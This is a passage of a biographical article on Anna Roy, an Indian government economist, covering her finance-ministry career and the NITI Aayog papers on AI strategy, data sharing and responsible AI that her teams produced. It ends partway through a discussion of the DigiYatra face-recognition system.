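# Anna Roy: Indian civil servant and NITI Aayog adviser on AI and data

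## An economist in the finance ministry, 1988 to 2016

Anna Roy is an Indian government economist who spent about twenty years in the finance ministry before moving to NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, in June 2016. She is notable mainly for leading the team there that wrote India's 2018 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence. Until then, she had spent her career on the financing of roads, power plants and banks.

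### The service and the think tank

Roy made her career in the Indian Economic Service (IES), the central government's service of professional economists. It is separate from the better-known Indian Administrative Service, whose officers are generalists. Roy entered through the open national examination that the Union Public Service Commission runs. The examination fills 60 per cent of the posts in the service's lowest grade, and officials promoted from junior posts fill the rest. Candidates for the examination need a postgraduate degree in economics or a closely related subject, and places are few. The 2016 notice, as reproduced in IAS Exam Portal's *(Notification) UPSC IES/ISS Examination*, advertised about 15.

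Officers reach every grade above the entry grade by promotion. The lowest grades are the Junior Time Scale (115 posts) and the Senior Time Scale (122), followed by the Junior Administrative Grade (146), whose longer-serving officers can move to a better-paid Non-Functional Selection Grade. Above that, the Senior Administrative Grade has 82 posts, the Higher Administrative Grade 20 and the Apex Scale three. These figures come from a review that the Cabinet approved in June 2023. With 50 reserve posts, the total is 538.

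Officers tend to be promoted in batches. In the Department of Economic Affairs' *Final Seniority List of Indian Economic Service Officers* (2026), thirteen economists who joined on 4 August 1995 all reached the Senior Administrative Grade on the same day in May 2016, almost 21 years later. Job titles vary by ministry, so an officer of that grade may be an Economic Adviser in one and a Joint Secretary in another. The titles Roy later held at NITI Aayog (Adviser, Senior Adviser and Principal Economic Adviser) all belong to the top three grades.

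The Cabinet created NITI Aayog by a resolution of 1 January 2015, published in full on PMINDIA, the prime minister's website. It replaced the Planning Commission, which dated from 1950. The prime minister chairs it, and the chief ministers of the states sit on its Governing Council. Its main task is to give central and state governments "strategic and technical advice". It can also design long-term policies and programmes, monitor their progress, give ministries a forum for settling differences, and build partnerships with universities and other think tanks.

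The resolution gives NITI Aayog no power to make binding rules or to license or fine companies. *Objectives and Features*, NITI Aayog's current description of itself, likewise describes its role as providing "directional and policy inputs". Its strategies, and every AI paper that Roy's teams went on to produce, therefore bind nobody until a ministry, a regulator or Parliament takes them up.

### Degrees, teaching and postings

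Roy earned a bachelor's degree in economics from Shri Ram College of Commerce in 1986 and a master's from the Delhi School of Economics in 1988, both at Delhi University. According to a World Bank biography, she lectured in economics at the university from 1988 to 1990. India Science and Technology's *Anna Roy*, a profile on a government portal, and PSU Watch's 2020 press release *NITI Aayog’s Anna Roy (IES) features in AIWMI’s list* also list a job as a lecturer at TERI (The Energy and Resources Institute, a research institute in New Delhi). Neither gives dates for the TERI job. She probably held it between 1990 and her entry into the service on 2 May 1992, but this is a guess.

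Her first posting came sixteen months after she joined the Indian Economic Service, and new officers train first. The service lists a probationary course for Roy at Delhi's Institute of Economic Growth, covering microeconomics, macroeconomics, public economics and quantitative methods. The only date given for the course is 17 September 1993, which is probably when it ended, since she began work three days later.

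Her official record sheet, in the version of 15 April 2026, gives these postings up to the end of May 2016:

| Dates | Post | Where | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Sep 1993 – 27 Dec 1993 | Research Officer | Planning Commission | Junior Time Scale |
| 27 Dec 1993 – 5 Jun 1996 | Research Officer | Department of Economic Affairs, Ministry of Finance | Junior Time Scale |
| 5 Jun 1996 – 9 Oct 2006 | Deputy Director | Department of Economic Affairs | Senior Time Scale |
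| 9 Oct 2006 – 31 May 2007 | Director | Department of Economic Affairs | Non-Functional Selection Grade |
| 11 Jun 2007 – 11 Dec 2008 | Director | Ministry of Civil Aviation | Non-Functional Selection Grade |
| 2 Feb 2009 – 12 Sep 2012 | Director | Department of Economic Affairs | Non-Functional Selection Grade |
| 1 Nov 2012 – 30 May 2015 | Director | Department of Financial Services, Ministry of Finance | Non-Functional Selection Grade |
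| 30 May 2015 – 31 May 2016 | Joint Secretary | Department of Financial Services | Senior Administrative Grade |

Roy's first stretch in the Department of Economic Affairs lasted thirteen years and five months, and her second lasted three years and seven months. She also spent three years and seven months in the Department of Financial Services. In total, she spent about twenty years and seven months in the finance ministry, out of less than 23 years of postings. Her two jobs in Financial Services are coded CSS, for the Central Staffing Scheme, through which the government fills senior ministry posts with officers from many services. All her earlier posts were in the IES's own cadre.

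### How far to trust the dates

A disclaimer below the record sheet makes the officer concerned responsible for the sheet's correctness. Neither the office that manages the service nor the government's computing centre vouches for it. The disclaimer is more than a formality because the sheet has changed over the years.

An earlier version, the Indian Economic Service's *Executive Record Sheet* of 2 January 2014, lists Roy at the Planning Commission from September 1993 to July 1996, instead of the three months in the current sheet. It also lists a second period there, as a Deputy Adviser, from June 2006 to September 2012, and omits Civil Aviation. On those dates, her time in the finance ministry up to 2016 falls to about eleven years, or thirteen and a half if an unexplained "F&I Division" was part of the ministry.

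The current sheet is probably more accurate. The World Bank biography dates from Roy's time as a director in Financial Services, so it is roughly as old as the 2014 sheet, but it agrees with the current one on the main points. In both, she started briefly in the Planning Commission's Transport Division in 1993, then moved to the Department of Economic Affairs, and worked in Civil Aviation at some point between 1996 and 2012. The two other profiles also mention Civil Aviation. Biographies like these usually come from the subject or her office, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The 2014 sheet also has clerical errors. It dates her entry into her grade to the year "-0001", and it gives one grade at the top of the page and a higher one in the list of postings.

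It may still be right on some details. It lists Roy at the Department of Pharmaceuticals from 12 September to 30 October 2012, which almost exactly fills a seven-week gap in the current sheet. It also records a promotion to the Junior Administrative Grade in November 2003. The current sheet lists her as a Deputy Director on the Senior Time Scale for more than ten years without a break, but the World Bank biography mentions a period as Joint Director, so the long entry may well omit a promotion.

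The biographies differ on when, and for whom, she worked as an officer on special duty, an official who works directly for a minister or senior civil servant on whatever that person assigns. The World Bank places her with the finance minister from February to July 2009. India Science and Technology places her with the finance minister and the finance secretary, the ministry's senior civil servant, "during 2009-2012". Both could be true if she moved from the minister's office to the secretary's in the summer of 2009. The record sheet lists neither job separately, only a directorship in Economic Affairs that began on 2 February 2009, which is consistent with the World Bank's starting month.

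The World Economic Forum's *Anna Roy*, a short first-person profile, dates the start of her government work to 1994. The discrepancy is minor, but every other record places her in the service by 1992 and in a post by the end of 1993.

### Roads, power plants and long loans

In the same profile, Roy describes her field as infrastructure, specifically "financing issues, sectoral reform and PPPs". A public-private partnership (PPP) is a long-term contract under which a private company finances, builds and usually runs a public facility such as a toll road, and earns its money back from users' fees or government payments. The Indian government said in its Economic Survey for 2005–06 that it was promoting PPPs because they saved money, brought in outside expertise, shared risk with private firms and let the state take on more projects at once.

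Infrastructure projects faced two financial problems. The first was that some projects would benefit the country but could not cover their costs from user fees. The government offered these projects viability gap funding, a grant that makes up part of the shortfall. The finance ministry administers the grants under the Government of India's *Scheme for Financial Support to Public Private Partnerships (PPPs) in Infrastructure*, and the head of the Department of Economic Affairs, where Roy spent most of these years, chairs the scheme's Empowered Committee. The second, harder problem was finding lenders willing to wait fifteen or twenty years for their money.

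That is the subject of the one substantial essay Roy published in this period. *Innovative Financing* (Roy, 2015) won a competition held between January and March 2015 by the Public-Private Infrastructure Advisory Facility, a multi-donor trust fund. The essay also ran on a World Bank blog under the same title, and the World Economic Forum republished it that July as *How India is financing infrastructure investment*. In a footnote, Roy describes the views as personal and credits the scheme to Gajendra Haldea, who "had authored this innovative financing mechanism".

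Her argument starts from how such projects raise money. About 30 per cent of the cost comes from the owners as equity and 70 per cent from lenders, and in India in the 2000s each likely source of loans was limited. The bond market was tiny, with listed corporate debt at 2 per cent of GDP. Regulation kept insurers and pension funds from lending to the single-project companies that build infrastructure, and the central bank capped foreign borrowing. That left the commercial banks, which take deposits for short or medium terms. A bank that lends this money for decades may have to repay depositors long before the borrower repays the loan. Banks also had little experience of loans whose only real security is a road's future tolls.

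The government's answer was the India Infrastructure Finance Company Limited (IIFCL), a state-owned lender that it set up in 2006. It worked like this:

- IIFCL borrowed at home and abroad with a government guarantee, which kept its interest costs low and spared it the large equity base that a new lender would otherwise need.
- It could lend up to 20 per cent of a project's cost, or about 30 per cent of the debt. Up to half of its lending could rank behind the other lenders' claims, which made it a cushion for them.
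- Commercial banks supplied the remaining 70 per cent of the debt and did the work of judging the project. IIFCL relied on the lead bank's assessment and so could keep its staff small.
- If a contract ended early, the government had to take the project over and repay the lenders.

IIFCL also lent for longer terms than the banks did, and Roy argues that this led them to lend for longer too. By March 2015 IIFCL had approved 342 projects worth about $110 billion, including $12 billion of its own lending, and had paid out $7.6 billion. Roads accounted for 47 per cent of the loans it had sanctioned and power for 40 per cent. Over roughly the same period, investment in infrastructure doubled from $240 billion in the five-year plan of 2002–07 to $480 billion in the next one, and the private share rose from 22 to 37 per cent. Roy calls the initiative "a resounding success" that played "a catalytic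 role" in the rise.

Roy explains the mechanism clearly and convincingly, but her claim about its effects is much weaker. By her own figures, bank lending to infrastructure was about $173 billion in 2013, and the amount IIFCL had paid out by 2015 equalled about 4 per cent of that. A small lender can still move a large market by going first, but to show that IIFCL did so, Roy would need a comparison with projects or years in which it played no part, and she does not offer one. She also credits standard contracts and faster approvals for the same boom. Her statement that the banks lent "without any Government exposure" is hard to reconcile with the buy-back rule, under which the government would repay those banks when a contract failed.

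The essay's timing was also awkward. In August 2013 K. C. Chakrabarty, a deputy governor of India's central bank, had already warned a conference of infrastructure financiers that delays had "badly hit" private interest in infrastructure, when the government's planners wanted the private share to reach about 48 per cent (Chakrabarty 2013). According to the World Bank's *India's Tryst with PPPs*, 73 national highway projects, covering some 8,300 kilometres of road, were stalled in early 2014 after the government had awarded the contracts. The roads ministry rescued 21 and terminated 43. In his 2015–16 budget speech, the finance minister conceded that the state would have to bear a major part of the risk in such projects. Roy's essay mentions none of these signs that the model was in trouble, perhaps because it was written for a competition for success stories.

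India's PPP programme survived, and the OECD ranks it among the world's largest, with nearly 2,000 projects at various stages. India set up another state-backed infrastructure lender in 2021, which suggests IIFCL had not closed the gap in long-term finance.

### On the boards of state banks

Roy's work moved closer to banking in the Department of Financial Services. The government owns a large part of India's banking system and appoints officials to the boards of the banks it controls. The department nominated Roy to the board of Corporation Bank on 23 May 2013. Business Standard's *Corporation Bank appoints nominee director* (2014) reports that a colleague replaced her on 16 April 2014. The government named her to the board of Dena Bank the same day. She left Dena Bank on 9 September 2015, as Business Standard's *Dena Bank announces cessation of director* (2015) reported, because the government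 wanted her at the larger Bank of India.

That month she also joined the board of IIFCL, the lender she had praised in print earlier in the year (Business Standard's *Govt nominates Anna Roy on board of Bank of India, IIFCL* (2015) reported both nominations). She wrote the essay before she became a director, though she already worked for the ministry responsible for the company.

These notices also provide a check on Roy's record sheet, because they come from the banks and the ministry, not from her own file. Those from 2013 to 2015 match the posts the sheet lists for those years. The last one, Business Standard's *Bank of India announces change in directorate*, reports that Girish Chandra Murmu, an Additional Secretary in the department, replaced her on Bank of India's board.

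## The national AI strategy of 2018 and how Roy came to lead it

Roy joined NITI Aayog on 1 June 2016, the day after she left the finance ministry. IndianBureaucracy.com's *Anna Roy appointed Adviser- Knowledge & Innovation Hub (KIH), NITI Aayog* describes the move as a lateral shift into an existing vacancy, and the Indian Economic Service lists her in the same grade before and after. She started as Adviser in the Knowledge and Innovation Hub, the half of NITI Aayog that does its think-tank work (the other half deals with the states). By June 2018 she was signing documents as Adviser for Industry. The date of the change is unclear because the official record gives only her rank, Adviser, up to 8 January 2019.

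None of Roy's earlier postings involved AI. According to FactorDaily, an Indian technology news site that interviewed her in June 2018, serious work on the subject began around mid-2017, when NITI Aayog called a meeting chaired by its chief executive, Amitabh Kant. It is unclear whether Roy attended. After the meeting, officials spent months asking academics, ministries and technology companies whether India needed AI at all.

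NITI Aayog received its formal mandate in the 2018–19 budget speech, when the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, told it to set up a national programme on AI. Four months later, on 4 June 2018, it published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper that fell well short of a programme. In the introduction, Kant calls the paper an "essential pre-read" and says that it deliberately leaves out execution and cost.

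### Who wrote it

Roy signed the acknowledgements, which credit four colleagues with "valuable contributions" to the writing: Arnab Kumar, Punit Shukla, Aalekh Sharan and Tanay Mahindru. Three more NITI Aayog staff supplied inputs. FactorDaily calls the paper "Roy-led" and Roy "instrumental in bringing out the paper", while Salzburg Global's profile *Arnab Kumar* describes Kumar as a co-author. Most likely, Roy ran the team, the four did most of the drafting, and Kant gave the paper the institution's backing. It is impossible to tell how much of the text is Roy's own, so it is safer to treat its arguments as NITI Aayog's and look for hers in the interview.

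Outside organisations also contributed to the strategy. Roy thanks Nvidia, Intel, IBM, McKinsey and Accenture, among others, and singles out Accenture for its help in producing the paper. Some of them had a commercial interest in the conclusions. The paper credits Nvidia, which sells AI chips, for the page proposing a large public AI computer. Accenture supplied the paper's main economic estimate, that AI could add 1.3 percentage points to India's annual growth rate by 2035.

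### Why these five sectors

The strategy based its case for government action on externalities, which are benefits or costs that fall on people other than the buyer and seller. Companies were already adopting AI where it raised their profits, as in banking and manufacturing, but they would do too little where much of the benefit went to people who never paid for it. NITI Aayog therefore chose five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport.

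Crop advice for small farmers shows how this can happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system to tell 1,000 farmers in a district when to sow would cost a company 300,000 rupees a season, and that the advice is worth 500 rupees to each farmer. The total benefit is 500,000 rupees, so the system is worth building. But farmers can easily pass the advice on. If one in five pays the full 500 rupees and forwards the text message to the neighbours, the company earns only 100,000 rupees and loses money, so it never builds the system. Similarly, a farmer who acts early on a pest warning also protects the fields next door, but will pay only for what the warning is worth on his or her own land.

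A government can pay the fixed cost, or lower it by sharing data it already holds. NITI Aayog tried sharing data in a pilot with IBM, in ten poor districts across seven states. IBM's model was to predict crop yields and give farmers real-time advice, using satellite images from the space agency, forecasts from the weather office and the government's soil tests.

NITI Aayog does not spell out these steps, and its evidence for the market failure is weak. It cites a McKinsey analysis that placed agriculture in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the potential value of AI. This could mean either that companies cannot capture the benefits or that AI had less to offer farms than factories. Some private supply also existed. About 50 Indian agricultural technology start-ups raised $313 million in 2016, and by 2017 Microsoft and ICRISAT, a crop research institute, were texting sowing advice to more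 than 3,000 farmers. NITI Aayog reports that yields rose by 10 to 30 per cent but does not say what it compared them with.

### Barriers and remedies

The executive summary lists five barriers to adopting AI:

- too little expertise in research and application
- poor access to usable data
- high costs and low awareness
- weak privacy and security rules, including none on making data anonymous
- little collaboration

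A later chapter lists six barriers. It leaves out the lack of collaboration, divides the lack of expertise into research and skills, and adds an "unattractive" intellectual property regime. One count found that 386 of the world's 22,000 AI researchers with doctorates were in India, and NITI Aayog's conversations suggested that fewer than 50 people there did serious research.

To remedy this, the paper proposed two tiers of research centre. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) would do basic research at leading universities, at 50 to 100 crore rupees each (a crore is ten million, so roughly $7 million to $15 million at the time). International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs), led by industry, would apply that research in the five sectors. Each ICTAI would get 200 to 500 crore rupees of public and private money for its first five years. A company with a majority of independent private-sector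 representatives in its management would choose and oversee the ICTAIs. They were thus planned as public-private partnerships, the field Roy had worked in for years, though there is no evidence of who proposed that form. The funding ranges also seem inconsistent with Kant's statement that the paper avoids financial detail.

NITI Aayog proposed a National AI Marketplace with sections for raw data, data labelling and finished models. Its example is a medical scanning centre with thousands of images and no AI staff. Without such a market, the images go unused or a large company buys them privately at an undisclosed price. The marketplace would let the centre sell them at a known price, with patients' consent, and leave the modelling to specialists. But a copy of a dataset is as good as the original, so a buyer can resell it. NITI Aayog proposed tracking ownership on a blockchain, a shared ledger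 that no single party controls. This would record sales made through the market but wouldn't prevent someone from copying a file and selling it elsewhere.

The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence has a chapter on ethics but makes few firm proposals there. Each research centre would have an ethics council, and the councils would together set standards for all the centres. NITI Aayog also suggested a negligence test that would give developers some protection from lawsuits if they had taken proper care in design and testing. Its later Responsible AI papers discussed these questions in more detail.

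### Roy's own views

Roy made the externality argument in the FactorDaily interview, saying that most AI had gone to sectors "with commercial interest" and that in others "we cannot depend on private motive to deploy AI". But she said industry was "much better" at building tools and should work with universities, while the government set the problems.

Roy expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. She cited a forecast from Nasscom, the IT industry's trade body. According to FactorDaily, the forecast was that 46 per cent of India's workforce would be in entirely new jobs by 2022, but in the strategy that figure also includes people in existing jobs with radically changed skills. Roy expected demand for AI specialists to grow by 60 per cent by the end of 2018.

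Even the weaker forecast was implausible for the country as a whole. According to the strategy, 49 per cent of Indian workers were in farming and related work. Unless AI also transformed farm work, about nine in ten of all other jobs would have had to be new or radically different within four years. Nasscom may have had a narrower workforce in mind. The date has passed, but nobody can check the forecast directly, because India's labour surveys record workers' industry and occupation but not whether their jobs are new. The forecast was also a poor reason for optimism, since workers whose jobs change radically may well lose them.

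Roy also went further than the strategy on medicine. The strategy describes software that would help general pathologists diagnose cancer in India, which has barely 2,000 pathologists experienced in the disease. Roy described a semi-trained person in a remote area who would collect samples and upload images, and added, "You would not require a pathologist." She may have meant only that no pathologist would need to be there in person.

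On privacy, she accepted that the government had to balance data use against ethics, and said that technology could protect people's data. But she said "we don't want privacy to be over hyped" to the point where data could not serve the greater good. The strategy has a different emphasis, and calls for "much higher standards" of privacy protection from AI tools than from human decision-makers.

Roy said that China simply announces a plan and goes all out, but that in India "without the states on board, we cannot implement anything", because health and education are state subjects. Education has actually been a shared responsibility of the central and state governments since the 1970s, though the states run most public schools. Agriculture is also a state subject, so three of the five chosen sectors depended on governments that NITI Aayog could only advise.

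### What the critics said

The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, responded within nine days. Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) welcomed the strategy in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* but listed many gaps, though their criticisms vary in strength.

The strategy deliberately omitted manufacturing and services, though Abraham and colleagues call this an oversight. The decision follows from the externality argument, since manufacturers were already buying AI. The omission of disabled people is harder to defend, because an earlier government task force had made accessibility one of its ten priorities and the strategy claimed to look for the greatest social impact. The ethics chapter explains one privacy-preserving technique, differential privacy, and the marketplace chapter mentions another, so it is only partly fair of Abraham and colleagues to fault the sections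 on data sharing for ignoring such techniques.

Abraham and colleagues make a stronger case about surveillance. The smart cities chapter recommends systems that "keep checks on people's movement" and scan social media for possible unrest. It also credits AI with a 27 per cent fall in crime in the city of Surat, with no evidence that AI was the cause. They object that such monitoring conflicts with due process and the need for reasonable suspicion. The strategy does not address this conflict, and its general privacy recommendations set no limits on the police or other state agencies.

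They also object to Kant's description of India as an "ideal test-bed" for AI that other developing countries could then adopt, because India had no comprehensive privacy law. The strategy calls for such a law but does not require it to be in place before testing begins. Parliament did not pass a data protection act until August 2023.

Another group, the digital rights organisation SFLC.in, focused on how the strategy would be carried out. Its *Welcome AI!* notes that soil monitoring would need heavy spending and training for farmers, and that NITI Aayog's paper does not explain how any of this would happen. Both groups complained that NITI Aayog had not invited public comments. Roy told FactorDaily that one consultation had taken place and that implementation came next.

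### Seven thousand crore rupees and two claimants

In May 2019, according to Analytics India Magazine, NITI Aayog circulated a cabinet note to ask for 7,500 crore rupees (a little over $1 billion) to implement the plan. The money was for five COREs, 20 ICTAIs and a computing platform called AIRAWAT. The sum is consistent with the 2018 price ranges of 4,250 to 10,500 crore rupees for the centres alone, some of it private money. Salzburg Global's profile credits Kumar, not Roy, with "driving the architecture" of this programme.

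The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had its own plans and thought it could do the job for 470 to 480 crore rupees, about a sixteenth of NITI Aayog's figure, according to Electronics For You. The size of the gap suggests that the two were costing different programmes, and the finance ministry's spending committee asked them to explain it. In September 2019 the committee sided with NITI Aayog and cleared 7,000 crore rupees to be spent by 2024–25, according to Roychoudhury and Alawadhi's *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal* in Business Standard.

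Even after the approval, electronics ministry officials complained of overlaps with their own work, and a NITI Aayog official replied that AI could not be one ministry's monopoly, according to Electronics B2B. By November the government had appointed a committee under its principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, to settle the dispute (Global Government Forum's *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* (2019)). In the end, the ministry was to run the AI mission and NITI Aayog was to help plan it, unnamed officials told the Economic Times in a story repeated in Communications Today's *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*. The decision probably dates from 2020.

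### AIRAWAT

In January 2020, while the dispute was still open, NITI Aayog published Singh and Mahindru's *AIRAWAT*, a detailed plan for the computing platform. Roy, by then a Senior Adviser, signed the introduction. India had two machines among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, down from five a year and a half earlier, and neither was built for AI. The paper proposed a single national facility of more than 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). The government would pay for it, a university would host it and a contractor chosen by open tender would build it. Researchers and start-ups across the country would use it through the cloud. Construction was to take six months once funds were approved.

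In her introduction, Roy compares AIRAWAT to the Unified Payments Interface, the public system behind India's boom in digital payments. The comparison is weak because one more payment costs that system almost nothing, whereas computing time used by one laboratory is unavailable to others. A better argument for public funding, which Singh and Mahindru also make, is that small users cannot afford the initial cost.

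The paper also overstates the machine's size by saying it would put India on a par with Japan. AI calculations use less precise numbers than traditional scientific computing, so the same hardware scores far higher in AI petaflops than in standard petaflops. The 2018 strategy had specified 100 AI petaflops, and the paper's own appendix lists Japan's main AI computer at 550.

A machine called AIRAWAT followed, but it took longer than six months. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, part of the electronics ministry, installed it in Pune. It entered the world ranking of supercomputers in 75th place in June 2023.

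### The IndiaAI Mission

In March 2024, six years after the budget speech, the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme on the scale NITI Aayog had wanted. It was placed under the electronics ministry, with 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years. According to PIB, the government's press office, the mission's original target was 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and it has reached 38,000.

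Unlike AIRAWAT, the mission relies on private companies to supply the chips, and the government subsidises their use, at about 65 rupees an hour. By July 2026 the mission had approved 15 suppliers and granted 9.3 million GPU-hours to 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Spread over 38,000 chips, that is about ten days of continuous use each, so the chip count reflects the capacity on offer more than what Indian researchers have received. Suppliers may look for other customers, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), which reports on 14 winning bidders. The government is also still pursuing public machines. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) mentions an order for an AI system of 1.1 exaflops (1,100 petaflops).

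The mission also backs 20 proposals for Indian-made AI models, including two from the start-up Sarvam AI with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The 2018 strategy included little about building general-purpose models of this kind, which barely existed then, but it suggested language technology for Indian languages as a possible "moonshot" project.

The names CORE and ICTAI are no longer used, but the government has kept the idea of a network of centres. In July 2026, the junior electronics minister told Parliament that the government had approved 58 AI centres of excellence and 543 data and AI labs (Webindia123's *Centre has approved 58 AI Centres of Excellence* (2026)). Only 27 of the labs were running that month.

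The mission has moved furthest from the 2018 plan on data. Instead of a market with prices, the electronics ministry issued a handbook in October 2026 on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026). Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the mission neglects data altogether. Over 40 per cent of its budget goes on computing, which gets cheaper every year without subsidy, while India's real advantage is the number of languages its people speak. This is close to the strategy's own reasoning about where public money should go, since private companies would undersupply collections of text and speech in small languages.

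## Senior posts in data and new technologies, 2019 to January 2024

Roy became a Senior Adviser at NITI Aayog in January 2019, seven months after the national AI strategy came out. In the next two and a half years she lost that title and regained it. The Indian Economic Service lists her posts as follows:

| Dates | Title | Grade | Category of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Jun 2016 – 8 Jan 2019 | Adviser | Senior Administrative Grade | IES cadre |
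| 8 Jan 2019 – 31 Oct 2020 | Senior Adviser | Senior Administrative Grade | Central Staffing Scheme |
| 2 Nov 2020 – 14 Jul 2021 | Adviser | Senior Administrative Grade | IES cadre |
| 14 Jul 2021 – 25 Jan 2024 | Senior Adviser | Higher Administrative Grade | IES cadre |

Roy's grade stayed the same in November 2020, when her title dropped from Senior Adviser to Adviser. In the IES's own posts at NITI Aayog, her title always matched her grade, with Adviser for the Senior Administrative Grade and Senior Adviser for the Higher Administrative Grade. But during her 22 months under the Central Staffing Scheme, she was a Senior Adviser while still in the Senior Administrative Grade. Most likely the higher title belonged to that post and she gave it up when the posting ended. It is unclear why she left her own service's cadre and came back without changing employer, or whether her duties changed.

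Roy ran the Data Management and Analysis division for most of this period. In her World Economic Forum profile, written when she was a Senior Adviser, she says she handled "the Industry vertical as well as Data Management". Little information is available about the division beyond its output. NITI Aayog files two of its three Responsible AI papers under Data Management and Analysis and the first under Science and Technology, although Roy signed all three.

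### Ledgers and consent

Two papers in 2020 covered how data should be stored and shared. In January, NITI Aayog published *Blockchain: The India Strategy*, about the kind of shared ledger its AI strategy had suggested for tracking datasets. The paper drew on pilots in tracing medicines, checking degree certificates and paying fertiliser subsidies, and warned that the technology would not suit every task. One limit is that a ledger makes entries hard to alter but cannot verify that they were true when recorded.

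In August, NITI Aayog published a draft called *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture*. Its idea was to let people use records that banks, tax offices and hospitals hold about them. A shopkeeper who wants a loan, for example, could show a lender her bank statements like this:

1. The lender sends a request to a consent manager, a company that handles permissions and nothing else. The request states which data the lender wants, why, and for how long.
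2. The consent manager shows the request to the shopkeeper, who approves or refuses it.
3. If she approves, the consent manager creates a signed electronic record of her consent and sends it to her bank.
4. The bank checks the record and sends the data to the lender in encrypted form, so that the consent manager cannot read it.
5. The shopkeeper can withdraw her consent, which stops further transfers.

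India's central bank already had rules for consent managers in finance, which it calls account aggregators, and several large banks joined the network in September 2021. The design gives people a clear record of what they agreed to, but it can't retrieve data the lender has already received, and a borrower who badly needs the loan can't easily refuse consent. Solving both problems requires a law as well as software, and India had not yet passed its data protection act.

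Roy was a Senior Adviser when both papers appeared. How much she contributed to either is unclear.

### Seven principles from the constitution

The 2018 strategy left most ethical questions for later. NITI Aayog began consulting on them with the World Economic Forum in 2019 and published a working document in July 2020. *Comments on the Working Document*, written by Mohandas, Basu and Tandon for the Centre for Internet and Society, called the document a "significant statement of intent" because it tied responsible AI to constitutional duties.

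The final version, NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), appeared in February 2021. It set out seven principles, which the second paper in the series defines briefly:

- Safety and reliability: a system should work as intended, with safeguards for the people it affects.
- Equality: it must treat people alike if their circumstances are alike in the ways that matter to the decision.
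- Inclusivity and non-discrimination: it should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of identity, deepen old social divisions or unfairly exclude people from services.
- Privacy and security: developers should protect the data they train it on and give access only to authorised people.
- Transparency: they should record how it was designed and how it works, and open it to outside audit "to the extent possible".
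- Accountability: everyone involved in designing, developing and deploying it must answer for their actions.
- Protection and reinforcement of positive human values: it should promote such values and not disturb social harmony.

NITI Aayog derived these from "constitutional morality", the idea that courts should judge by the constitution's values rather than popular opinion. It credits the Supreme Court with developing the idea in two gay rights cases, Naz Foundation and Navtej Johar, but it was the Delhi High Court that decided Naz Foundation, in 2009. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling before adopting the same view in Navtej Johar in 2018.

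Some principles follow the constitution more closely than others. The non-discrimination principle lists religion, race, caste, sex, descent, place of birth and residence, the same grounds as Article 16 on public employment. The principle on positive human values is much vaguer. It covers "social harmony", which nearly any system that carries political argument could disturb, so a government could cite it to restrict speech that the constitution protects.

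NITI Aayog also limited the paper to narrow AI, systems built for one task. This was reasonable in early 2021, but it left the principles poorly suited to the general-purpose chatbots that spread less than two years later, whose risks depend largely on what each user asks.

### Matching rules to risk

The second paper, *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), dealt with enforcement. Published that August, it recommended that regulation grow stricter as the potential for harm increases. Where the risk is low, companies would regulate themselves, and people would have a way to complain. Where the risk is unclear, the government would first try the system in a sandbox (a supervised trial with relaxed rules) or a limited deployment. Where a system could violate fundamental rights or is very likely to cause harm, the government should consider making responsible practices compulsory.

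NITI Aayog's earlier draft, *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, used the example of face recognition to show why the same technology may need different rules in different settings.

Some phones unlock when they recognise their owner, who chooses to turn the feature on and types a code if it fails. Under the August scheme, a company selling such a phone would use the seven principles as a guide and handle complaints, but would not need anyone's approval.

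Suppose a city's police want cameras that compare every passer-by with a list of suspects. Nobody has agreed to this, and a mistake can lead to an arrest. The system would probably count as high-risk, so the government could require the police and their supplier to follow the principles. Because a public body is buying it, the contract should state who is liable if the principles aren't followed. A committee of technical, legal and social science experts could review the project, and a small trial could come before wider use. The draft also mentioned independent audits for the riskiest private systems.

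The scheme is weakest in this second case because it relies on existing regulators, and India has them for banking, insurance, securities and medicine, but not for police surveillance. Satish and Syal also don't list high-risk uses, leaving that to a new Council for Ethics and Technology, working with the authorities in each sector.

The council was to be an independent advisory body covering all digital technology. Its members would include computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists, companies, civil society groups and experts on security and the environment. It would update the principles, write model contracts for public buyers and help regulators avoid contradicting each other. It was to be modelled on Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and a similar council in Singapore. It would have no power to stop anything, so ministries could ignore its advice.

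The final paper is softer than the draft on ethics committees. NITI Aayog had proposed detailed terms of reference for these committees, which would recommend whether to approve each system and make sure that organisations protected whistleblowers. Satish and Syal kept the expert committee as an option for complex government projects but dropped the terms of reference and the whistleblower protection.

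### Face recognition at the airport

In November 2022 NITI Aayog applied the principles to DigiYatra, a system that lets air passengers use their face as a boarding pass. It published the results in *Responsible AI for All* (2022), a draft written with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a New Delhi think tank. Passengers enrol through an app that keeps a verified identity on their phone, and they share this identity with the airport before a flight. Cameras at the entrance, security and boarding gates then check that their face matches. The airport is supposed to delete the face data 24 hours after departure, and passengers who do not enrol can show their documents to a guard.

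The draft distinguishes one-to-one matching, which checks whether a person is who they claim to be, from one-to-many matching, which searches for a face in a large collection. DigiYatra uses the first and police watchlists use the second. A small error rate matters much more in a one-to-many search. In a hypothetical example, if cameras scan 100,000 people a day and wrongly match one in a thousand to a watchlist, they flag 100 innocent people. Even if the system also catches all five wanted people who pass that day, about 95 per cent of its alerts are wrong.

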